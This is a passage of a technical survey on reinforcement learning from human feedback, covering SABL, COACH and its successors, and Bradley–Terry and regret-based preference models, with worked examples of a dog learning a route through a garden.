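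In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried the method with 26 people, who labelled moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. On one board, a learner averaged 462 points with these people's labels, 444 with labels from a simulated expert, and 426 with none. The simulated expert knew only one winning policy and marked any other move as wrong, including some good ones, whereas people accepted several ways of winning. It is therefore risky to assume that a trainer has exactly one right action in mind.

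### SABL: what silence means

The people in this study said nothing about 30% of the moves. TAMER ignored silence, but Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues treat it as part of the message in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. Silence suggests a mistake if the trainer praises good actions and lets mistakes pass, but approval if the trainer only punishes mistakes.

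Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer's style with three numbers. The first, ε, is the probability that the trainer misjudges an action. The other two are the probabilities of staying silent after an action that seems correct, μ⁺, and after one that seems wrong, μ⁻. The probability of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was correct, and

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was wrong.

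A trainer who mostly praises might have ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. Silence then has a probability of 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one, so each silence shifts the odds towards "wrong" by a factor of about six. Explicit praise shifts them towards "correct" by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε, or 19. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions, so the learner can infer nothing from it.

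A learner rarely knows a trainer's style in advance, so a second version, I-SABL, infers it. In situations where explicit feedback has already revealed the right action, the learner can check whether the trainer tends to fall silent after right actions or after wrong ones. It then scores each action as

α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences.

The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive if this trainer's silence seems to mean approval, and negative if it seems to mean criticism.

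Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase rats that approached from twelve points. SABL learned all twelve correct responses in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that averaged feedback as a numerical reward. This version of SABL assumed that μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal, so its advantage came from how it handled explicit feedback, not from interpreting silence. In a second study, I-SABL, which does interpret silence, learned all twelve responses in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL.

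Trainers differed in how they used praise and punishment. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified 227 sessions from these two studies. The trainer mostly praised in 125 sessions, both praised and punished in 93, mostly punished in six, and seldom did either in three. The studies had deliberately recruited dog trainers, who often use rewards alone. Paid online workers training the same dog both praised and punished in 151 of 178 sessions.

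A learner that misreads a trainer's silence can do worse than one that ignores it. In simulations with a trainer who mostly praised, Loftin and colleagues found that a version of SABL that expected mostly punishment usually failed to learn the task. A version that ignored silence needed 153 steps on average, and I-SABL needed 69.

Telling people what silence will mean is not a reliable solution. Cederborg and colleagues told some teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Even then, the learner performed better when it treated their silence as approval. But the recorded moves were better than random, so a learner that assumed every move was good already had an advantage.

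### When the message depends on the learner

The main objection to these models is that they leave out the learner's past behaviour. They make the probability of a reaction depend only on the state, the action, the target policy and perhaps the trainer's style. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback also depends on what the learner usually does.

The owner first praised the detour with +6 and later scolded it with −4, which are +0.6 and −0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1. In the Bayesian learner by Ho and colleagues, feedback f multiplies the odds that an action is correct by e^(2f). If the odds start at 1 to 1, the praise raises them to 3.3 to 1. One scolding lowers them to 1.5 to 1, and a second to 0.67 to 1. The learner wrongly treats the owner's change of standard as conflicting evidence about whether the detour is correct, as when the "right" and "wrong" labels cancelled out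 in Advise.

A standard that only makes praise weaker does less harm than one that replaces praise with silence, since weak praise still counts in favour of the action. With the numbers above for a trainer who mostly praises, two silences outweigh one praise. A satisfied trainer who stops reacting, as some of Cobot's users did, could therefore lead SABL to abandon correct behaviour. I-SABL can revise its estimate of the trainer's style, but it fits one style to the whole history. In the first of the two studies, Loftin and colleagues found that trainers changed style between the first and second halves of about 15% of sessions. They suggest extending the model to allow for such changes.

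Supporters of this view can reply that feedback is still a message, and that the models need a better account of how people compose it. People seem to consider a teacher's expectations when they interpret praise. Ho and colleagues cite research in which learners who believed that the teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, because criticism implied that the teacher thought they could do better. Ho and colleagues therefore propose that the likelihood of feedback should depend on the teacher's belief about the learner's competence as well as on whether the action was correct.

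This would resolve the owner's apparent contradiction. Suppose the learner assumes that the owner praises whatever is closer to the target than the dog's usual behaviour and scolds whatever is further away. The early praise for the detour and the later scolding, which previously cancelled out, then both fit if the target is the shortest route. The scolding would not fit if the target were the detour.

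Another possible reply is that the target changes because people teach in stages. The early praise would then have been accurate for an easier lesson, "stay off the flowerbeds", and the scolding would belong to a harder one. A learner could allow for this by giving less weight to old feedback, but it would lose information whenever the target had stayed the same.

To use the first solution, the learner has to know how competent the trainer thinks it is. It may be able to estimate this well enough from its own record. In Experiment 2a, people's daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its scripted ability. Their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

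## Feedback as a comment on improvement

A learner can use both the early praise for the detour and the later scolding without working out what the owner thinks of the detour. It can adjust its habits slightly after each reaction and then discard the reaction. This works if each reaction compares an action with what the dog usually does at the time. Praise then means that the dog should take the detour more often than it does now, and scolding means that it should take it less often. Both were good advice when the owner gave them.

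MacGlashan and colleagues proposed this interpretation in 2017, along with an experiment on how people give feedback and an algorithm that learns from that feedback. The experiment supports only part of the interpretation, but the algorithm does not depend on all of it.

### One step, three histories

MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. These correspond to trampling the flowerbeds, taking the detour and taking the shortest route in the garden example.

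Each participant watched the dog make three walks and responded to every step on a slider from −50 to 50. Labels along the slider ranged from a mild electric shock to treats, with "do nothing" at 0. On the first two walks the dog behaved as its label had promised. On the third walk every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The measurement was the response to the first step of that third walk:

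| First two walks | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

All three groups rated the same step, but people who had seen a bad dog rated it significantly higher than the alright and good groups did (p < 0.01 for both comparisons). The alright and good groups did not differ significantly from each other. If people had judged only the action, all three groups should have given similar ratings.

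This contradicts the assumption in TAMER, Advise and SABL that the learner's current habits make no difference to the feedback. The instructions specified the fastest safe route, so a trainer who simply labelled actions right or wrong should have scolded the learner for the detour in every group.

The evidence that ratings after a bad dog were positive, and not just less negative, is weaker. The median was +24, so at least half of that group praised the step, but the mean was much lower because some people gave it strongly negative ratings. The mean was significantly above zero only on a one-sided test (p < 0.05), which is defensible because MacGlashan and colleagues had predicted the direction. They do not report how many people took part.

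### How well the advantage fits

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. In the garden, the advantage of a detour is +6 for a dog that always tramples, 0 for one that always takes the detour, and −4 for one that always takes the shortest route.

The ratings for the bad dog and the good dog have the sign that the advantage predicts. The alright dog had not changed, so the advantage predicts a rating of about 0, but its mean rating was −18.3, significantly below 0 (p < 0.01). The advantage also predicts the harshest rating for the good dog, the only one that had got worse. But its mean rating was milder than the alright dog's, although that difference could be due to chance.

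One possible explanation is that people combine a comment on improvement with a fixed verdict on the action. Suppose the owner takes off 3 points for any detour, whatever the dog did before, and adds the advantage:

| First two walks | Advantage alone | Verdict alone | Both together | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +6 | −3 | +3 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 0 | −3 | −3 | −18.3 |
| Good | −4 | −3 | −7 | −10.8 |

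The 3 points are invented and the scales are not comparable, but the combination gives the right sign in every row. It could also explain why participants in Ho and colleagues' study kept praising correct steps by a dog that had performed perfectly for days. Those steps have zero advantage, but a fixed verdict on them would still be positive.

The combination does not explain why the alright dog fared worst, if that result is real, but frustration might. Many participants had probably scolded this dog for its detour on the first two walks, and it then took the same route a third time, whereas the good dog had made only one mistake. If frustration is the reason, feedback also depends on whether the learner seems to have ignored earlier feedback, which the advantage leaves out. The design also makes it hard to tell where people's standards came from, because participants both heard that the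 dog was bad and saw it behave badly.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than MacGlashan and colleagues make. Trainers judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before, and they tend to praise an improvement on bad behaviour even if it falls short of the goal. The experiment does not show that their ratings match the advantage.

### Fading praise and tired trainers

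People often give less feedback as training goes on, as Isbell and colleagues found with Cobot. This would happen if people used feedback to comment on improvement, because a learner that already behaves well has little left to improve. But trainers may instead give less feedback because they are tired.

The dog experiment largely avoids this problem because everyone rated the same step at the same point in a short session. Tiredness might weaken a rating, but it could hardly turn a scolding into praise. However, three short walks cannot show how much of the fading in longer sessions is due to fatigue.

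In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox and colleagues (2012) give some reason to think fatigue is not the whole explanation. They programmed a learner to choose actions it estimated to be worse whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. Trainers of this learner gave more feedback overall, so they evidently could still respond when the learner seemed to need it.

### Three teaching habits

Textbooks on changing behaviour recommend three habits that all make feedback depend on the learner's current policy. The advantage reproduces each of them, as the values for the dog show:

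| What the dog usually does | V | Trampling | Detour | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tramples | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Tramples half the time, detours half the time | 3 | −3 | +3 | +7 |
| Always detours | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Always takes the shortest route | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The first habit is *diminishing returns*, in which praise fades as the learner adopts a behaviour. As the dog switches from trampling to the detour, praise for the detour drops from +6 to +3 to 0. This saves the trainer effort and lets training end gradually, without an announcement.

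The second is *differential feedback*, or praise proportional to the improvement. A dog that has always trampled the flowerbeds gets +6 for a detour and +10 for the shortest route. Varying the size of the reward can draw the learner's attention to the most important behaviour.

The third is *rewarding improvement*, which means praising a half-way step at first and blaming it later. The detour goes from praise to blame in this way between the first row and the last. If a dog moves directly from trampling to the shortest route, the detour's advantage reaches zero when the dog takes the shortest route 60% of the time. Rewarding improvement gives the learner a direction to follow even when it is unlikely to find the best behaviour by chance. MacGlashan and colleagues also call this habit "policy shaping", which is unrelated to *Policy Shaping*, the paper by Griffith and colleagues that introduced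 Advise.

The last row contains no positive numbers, so a trainer whose feedback exactly matched the advantages would never praise a perfect dog and would only scold it for lapses.

### From the policy gradient to COACH

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It starts from a standard result about improving a policy in small steps. The policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers, θ. For the dog at the gate, these could be one preference score for each route. Let ρ be the return that the policy can expect from the start of a walk. The learner needs the gradient of ρ, written ∇ρ, which is the direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest. Richard Sutton and colleagues derived it in 1999:

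∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a).

The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. The weight d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The term ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. The formula adds up these directions, with more weight on valuable actions and on states the policy visits often.

A learner cannot usually calculate the whole sum, but it can estimate it by acting. It reaches states about as often as d(s) requires and picks each action with probability π(s, a). Frequent actions would then count too often, so the learner divides by π(s, a). After each action it makes the update

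Δθ = α × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a) × f,

where α is a small constant, the learning rate, and f is the trainer's feedback. On average this follows the gradient if f equals Q(s, a).

The trainer can also subtract any standard b from f, as long as b is the same for every action in that state. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total. The terms ∇π(s, a) therefore add up to zero across the actions, and still do when multiplied by b. Subtracting V(s) makes f the advantage. With exact feedback of this kind and suitable learning rates, COACH settles on a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

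In an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic uses programmed rewards to estimate how much better or worse each step went than expected. In COACH, a person replaces the critic.

As an example, suppose the dog takes the detour 90% of the time and the shortest route 10% of the time. V is then 6.4, so the detour has an advantage of −0.4 and the shortest route +3.6. With the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, called softmax, and α = 0.1, COACH changes the score for the shortest route as follows:

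| Route taken | Probability | Feedback | Change in score for the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.9 | −0.4 | +0.004 |
| Shortest | 0.1 | +3.6 | +0.324 |

The average change is 0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.324 = +0.036 per walk. Now suppose the owner is in a bad mood and lowers all feedback by another 5 points. The feedback becomes −5.4 and −1.4, and the changes become +0.054 and −0.126. The average is 0.9 × 0.054 − 0.1 × 0.126, which is again +0.036. The owner scolds the dog even for taking the shortest route, but on average the dog learns to prefer that route just as quickly, though less smoothly.

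The mean of −18.3 for the unchanged dog, which the advantage could not explain, need not be a problem for COACH, because a standard that is too high for every action cancels out. COACH requires the feedback for different actions in the same state to differ by as much as their values do while the learner's habits stay the same. The dog experiment did not test this, because it varied the dog's history and kept the action the same.

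A trainer's standard no longer cancels out if the trainer reacts to only some actions. If the bad-tempered owner stopped commenting on detours but still gave −1.4 for the shortest route, the average change would be about −0.013, and the dog would learn to avoid the best route.

To give an exact advantage, a trainer would also need to know the learner's policy, which they can only estimate by watching. Misjudging how well the dog usually does is harmless if it only shifts the standard. But Q depends on what the dog will do after the action, so an owner who overestimates the dog's later behaviour may overpraise the first step of a difficult route. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how learners can use feedback than to whether users can tell if their feedback improved a policy.

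### COACH on a robot

A robot may act thirty times a second, far too fast for a person to judge every action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore developed a real-time version of COACH:

1. The learner picks an action according to its policy and observes the new state.
2. It adds up any feedback that has arrived since the previous step. Pressing a button several times makes f larger.
3. It looks back d steps, to allow for the trainer's reaction time of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and calculates ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a) for the action it took then.
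4. It multiplies a running total, called an *eligibility trace*, by a number λ between 0 and 1, and adds the result of step 3.
5. It changes θ by α × f × the trace. If f is zero, the policy stays as it is.

The trace lets one reaction affect a series of earlier actions, with the most recent affected most. In a simulated grid where the feedback was just the task's own reward, most of it given at the goal, COACH performed poorly without the trace but learned reasonable behaviour with λ = 0.9. Because of step 5, a trainer who is satisfied or bored can also stop giving feedback without undoing earlier lessons.

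MacGlashan and colleagues tested this version on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forwards, move backwards, turn either way or do nothing. They set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. For the +1 and −1 buttons, λ was 0.95, so the influence of an earlier action halved about every 0.45 seconds. For the +4 button, λ was 0.9999, so the influence took nearly four minutes to halve and one press could reinforce a long sequence of actions.

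The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
- backing off from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far;
- following the ball;
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- going to the cylinder.

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time to check that it worked. The trainer taught the back-and-forth behaviour in two halves, first with the ball alone and then with the cylinder alone. For the last behaviour, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then pressed +4 to reinforce everything the robot had done on the way. TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, partly because it tended to forget earlier lessons.

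The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew the algorithm and deliberately used fading and proportionate praise. The trials therefore show that COACH can use such feedback at the speed of a real robot, but not that people without this knowledge would provide it. The robot also used a variant of the rule derived above that adjusts the preference scores directly.

### The missing discount factor

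The COACH update does not include the discount factor γ. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) argue in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on a worse policy as a result. In their example, a learner can go left and receive 4 followed by 10, or go right and receive 10 at once and nothing more. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.6. If the trainer gives these rewards as feedback, COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and always goes left. At γ = 0.3, this gives a return of 7 instead of 10.

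The proposed fix is E-COACH, or episodic COACH, which multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the current attempt began. It also sets λ to 1 so that the trace does not fade. Over a whole attempt, these changes multiply each action's gradient by the discounted sum of the feedback that followed it. If the feedback is the task's reward, this sum is the return, whose average is Q, as the gradient formula requires.

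Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges for three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, the advantage, or a 1 for each action that matches the target policy and a 0 for any other. The proof for the advantage relies on later advantages averaging to zero, which they do because actions chosen by the current policy are on average exactly as good as that policy.

These proofs assume a trainer who sticks to one of the three formulas and applies it to every action without error. They do not cover silence, delay or a mixture of formulas, such as the fixed verdict plus advantage that would give the right signs in the dog experiment. Under advantage feedback, the trainer must also know the learner's policy exactly at every moment. Convergence can mean reaching a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy is not the best.

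The objection is much weaker against COACH as MacGlashan and colleagues intended it to be used. A trainer who gives advantages as feedback has already accounted for discounting, because Q and V include γ. In the example at γ = 0.3, such a trainer would praise going right. Shah and colleagues accept that COACH should converge with advantage feedback, although their abstract lists it among the kinds of feedback under which COACH can go wrong. They also acknowledge that people do not typically give the immediate reward as feedback, even though their example depends on trainers doing so.

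Even with advantage feedback, COACH gives a comment on the hundredth step as much weight as one on the first, whereas d(s) gives later states less weight. This matters mainly when the same parameters in θ control early and late behaviour, and improving one makes the other worse.

### When old comments go out of date

On the TurtleBot, COACH relied on features that the researchers had designed by hand to pick out the ball and the cylinder. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended it to a neural network that learns from raw images. Their version, Deep COACH, has three additions that reduce the amount of feedback it needs:

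- Before training, part of the network learns to compress 10,000 images of the environment, and then stays fixed.
- The learner stores stretches of up to ten steps, each ending in a reaction from the trainer, and learns from them repeatedly.
- An extra term in the update stops the policy from becoming too certain, so that a few reactions are enough to change what the learner does.

Two people trained Deep COACH in the video game Minecraft on two separate tasks, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred reactions. The original COACH, which used a simpler policy, sometimes became so fixed on one action that no amount of feedback could change it. As in earlier studies, the trainers reacted less as the learner improved, and they had almost stopped by the end of the patrol task. But the trainers were experts who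 had designed the method, and the results come from only five runs of one task and three of the other.

Storing feedback is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a comment on improvement. Deep COACH adjusts for how much more or less likely the learner has become to take a stored action, but it cannot adjust for a change in the trainer's standard. In the garden, the +1 for the dog's first detour would still count as +1 after the dog had learned the shortest route, even though the owner would now scold it for a detour. Arumugam and colleagues saw brief lapses late in the patrol task after updates from stored experience. They attributed these to neural networks' tendency to forget, but outdated praise could have had the same effect.

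*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes a similar problem in D-COACH, which is a different algorithm despite its name. In D-COACH, the teacher corrects an action by giving a direction, such as further to the left. A stored correction refers to what the robot did at the time, so if the robot has since improved, the correction can push it in the wrong direction. D-COACH therefore keeps only recent corrections. A related method, BD-COACH, learns to predict what correction the teacher would give to the robot's current action.

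The problem also arises without human trainers. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), any signal that depends on the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a stationary reward. This includes most curiosity rewards and most signals based on the learner's own value estimates.

A learner that must continue without its trainer cannot simply discard old feedback. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recordings of 50 people who had each rated learners in three video games, moving a slider continuously for five or ten minutes per game. An earlier method, GUIDE, had used these ratings to train a reward model that took over when the person left. Ji and Chen found that the same person often rated clips very differently when they looked almost identical but came from different moments. They suggest that people reward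 exploration at first and later expect the learner to head for the goal.

This is consistent with a moving standard, but it is weaker evidence than the dog experiment. Raters whose attention lapsed would also rate similar clips differently, and two clips that look alike can deserve different ratings if, for example, the learner has found the treasure in only one of them. Ji and Chen did not test whether ratings became harsher as the learner improved.

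Their remedy does not depend on the direction in which the standard moves. They assume that it stays roughly constant for five seconds, and compare ratings only within windows of that length. If two clips are worth Q₁ and Q₂ and the person judges both against the same standard b, the difference between the ratings is

(Q₁ − b) − (Q₂ − b) = Q₁ − Q₂,

so b drops out. Each window contains ten clips and therefore gives 45 pairs. A difference of less than 5% of the rating scale counts as a tie. The reward model then learns which clip in each pair the person preferred, instead of learning to predict the ratings themselves.

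With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, this method worked better than GUIDE in all three games, and removing the five-second limit made the results worse. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game, a search for treasure. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair of clips, which gave the best results in every game. Comparing ratings over a few seconds can remove the effect of a slow change in someone's standard, but it cannot correct careless ratings.

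## Feedback as a choice between two attempts

Ji and Chen collected ratings and later turned them into comparisons, but a trainer can also compare attempts directly. If people judge each attempt against others anyway, it seems sensible to show them two and ask which is better. The owner then doesn't have to decide whether a detour deserves +6 or −4, and any standard that applies equally to both walks cancels out.

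Christiano and colleagues brought this approach to large neural networks. Their trainers watched pairs of video clips, each lasting one to two seconds. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair.

### From choices to rewards

The learner needs a reward for each action, but the trainer supplies only choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. If two clips have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person chooses the first is

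P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

Suppose the shortest route home is worth 2.5 and the detour 1.5. The difference is 1, so the owner chooses the shortest route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Training works backwards from the choices, so if the owner picks the shortest route 73 times out of 100, the reward model learns to score the two walks about 1 point apart. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

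The 27 choices of the detour are useful because they show how close the two walks are. An owner who chose the shortest route every time would reveal which walk is better, but not by how much. This matters when an action can turn out well or badly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a gamble that has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points, while the safe action gives 0. Someone who always picks the better outcome will rank the prize first, the safe 0 second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10.

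### Are comparisons more consistent than ratings?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring, especially in simulated robotics tasks. They also trained reward models on each kind of feedback, using a program that generated all the feedback from each task's true reward. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, but neither kind was consistently better in Atari games. This result shows that comparisons can be easier for a reward model to learn from, but it is not evidence about human consistency.

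More direct evidence comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of the same paintings. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and their advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

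This is good evidence that different people use a rating scale differently, but weaker evidence about whether one person's judgements stay the same over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) ran a small test of this by showing people the same pairs of chatbot answers in two sessions. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers kept only the "much better" judgements for testing their models.

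How consistent people appear therefore depends heavily on which pairs they see. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), two raters agreed 95% of the time on average about which of two captions better fitted its image, but the captions in many pairs differed widely in quality. As a learner improves, its attempts may become more alike and harder to compare.

Comparisons can also take more work. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that teaching a simulated robot a simple behaviour such as walking takes over 700 comparisons. Its method lets people compare whole groups of clips, and experts recorded 86.7% more preferences this way than with single pairs. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) suggests that ratings can be cheaper to collect, while comparisons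 are better for ordering the top candidates once these have been identified.

### What comparisons leave out

Suppose the dog tramples the tulips on one walk and the roses on another. The owner may prefer the first walk, but the dog cannot learn from that choice that both were unacceptable. Some researchers add buttons that let people judge both options together. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), listeners comparing computer-generated voices in Indian languages could answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The researchers then ranked the systems with a Bradley–Terry model. The standard formula uses only the differences between scores, so such a ranking does not show whether even the best voice is good enough. For the same reason, a ranking on Chatbot Arena can stay stable while voters become harder to please.

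The missing information can also change what a learner does. Suppose the dog loses 1 point for each step until it is inside, so it should take the shortest route. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step raises the total for any two-step clip by 4 points, so the difference between two such clips stays the same and the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choices. But the dog now gains 1 point for each step it stays outside, so its best policy is never to go in. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish these two reward functions.

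Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing endings, as Knox and Stone had done. For example, if a robot fell over, the attempt continued with a penalty. Knox and colleagues suspect this problem is partly why researchers so often use tasks of fixed length. Another remedy is to let some clips run past the end of the task, with a reward of exactly 0 for every step after it. A clip in which the dog goes in early then has fewer steps to which the constant can be added, so the constant affects the predicted choices and the learner can estimate it.

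Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) argue in *Relative Value Learning* that only differences in value matter for choosing actions. This is compatible with the garden example, because they add the constant to the value of every state and change the rewards to match, whereas the example adds it to the reward for every step. Their method also has difficulty with endings. The value at the end of a task is 0, so the difference between any other state and the end is that state's absolute value, which their method does not learn. They have to rearrange the calculation so that it doesn't need this value.

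### Two models of what people compare

So far, the Bradley–Terry formula has used the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues doubt that people choose this way. They propose that people prefer the clip that departs less from the best available behaviour. They measure this departure by its *regret*:

regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end)).

R is the total reward in the clip, and V* is the return that the best policy would achieve from a given state. Regret is therefore the return that the learner lost during the clip. This version ignores discounting and assumes actions have predictable results. The regret model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with −regret in place of total reward.

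The two models can disagree. Suppose again that the dog loses 1 point with each step until it is inside. In one clip, the dog starts five steps from the house and walks two steps towards it. One of these steps crosses a patch of thistles, where the dog loses an extra point, but it would lose more by going around. In the other clip, the dog starts three steps from the house and walks two steps away from it over smooth grass.

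| | Towards the house | Away from the house |
|---|---|---|
| V* at the start | −6 | −3 |
| Total reward in the clip | −3 | −2 |
| V* at the end | −3 | −5 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |
| Probability of being chosen, sum-of-reward model | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Probability of being chosen, regret model | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The sum-of-reward model predicts that the owner will usually prefer the dog that walks away, because it avoided the thistles. The regret model predicts with probability 0.98 that the owner will prefer the walk towards the house, which seems much closer to what an owner would choose.

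The regret of a clip equals minus the sum of its advantages, if each advantage measures an action against the best policy instead of the learner's current one. This model's standard therefore stays the same as the learner improves, unlike the one MacGlashan and colleagues proposed.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people. Participants first learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and ordinary moves cost a dollar or two. They then compared short clips of the van's movements. The researchers scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to people's actual choices. The regret model scored 0.57, the sum-of-reward model 0.62, and random guessing 0.69, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual choice.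 The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the sum-of-reward model did, and with about 180 or more, both always led to it. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the sum-of-reward model. Without them, it led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

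### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, describe a similarity that may explain why the sum-of-reward model has worked so well even if people choose by regret. The regret and sum-of-reward models both add up one number per step and put the totals into the same formula. If people choose by regret, an algorithm that expects rewards will therefore learn advantages, measured against the best policy, and treat them as rewards.

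This mistake is harmless if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so at any discount factor a learner maximises its total by always taking the best action. Treating advantages as rewards is also equivalent to adding one of the progress bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell described, which don't change which policy is best, with V* as the potential.

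Learned advantages contain errors, however, and comparisons may not reveal an error that is the same for every step. In the garden without thistles, a step towards the house has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. Suppose the learner overestimates both by 1.5. It expects +1.5 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so pacing earns 1 point per round trip and the dog never goes in. If it underestimates both by 0.5, every step loses points and the dog wants to end the walk however it can, which is the danger Knox and Stone saw in all-negative rewards.

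Knox and colleagues tested this idea with simulated choices in 90 small grid worlds. They compared learners that added up the learned advantages with learners that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the total reward around the most rewarding loop predicted which would do better. Including clips that ran past the end of the task reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

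Taking the action with the highest learned number avoids the problem, because a constant error does not change which action ranks highest. TAMER chooses actions this way. Chatbot developers have usually done something similar, treating each reply as a separate task and ignoring its effect on later turns. Knox and colleagues consider this hard to justify if the reward model has learned rewards, but reasonable if it has learned advantages.

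### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to get people to choose the way a model assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some people each clip's total reward or regret, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to use total reward, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to use regret.

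| Change | People per group | Shift towards total reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different task | 10 | Significant | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Significant, small | Not significant |

Training people to calculate regret may have tired them too much to apply it to a new task. People's choices also fitted regret fairly well without training, which left less room for improvement. In another version of the delivery task, where tunnels moved the van to random places, a question designed to encourage a third model instead shifted people significantly towards regret. So the wording of a question can change people's answers in ways its designers did not intend.

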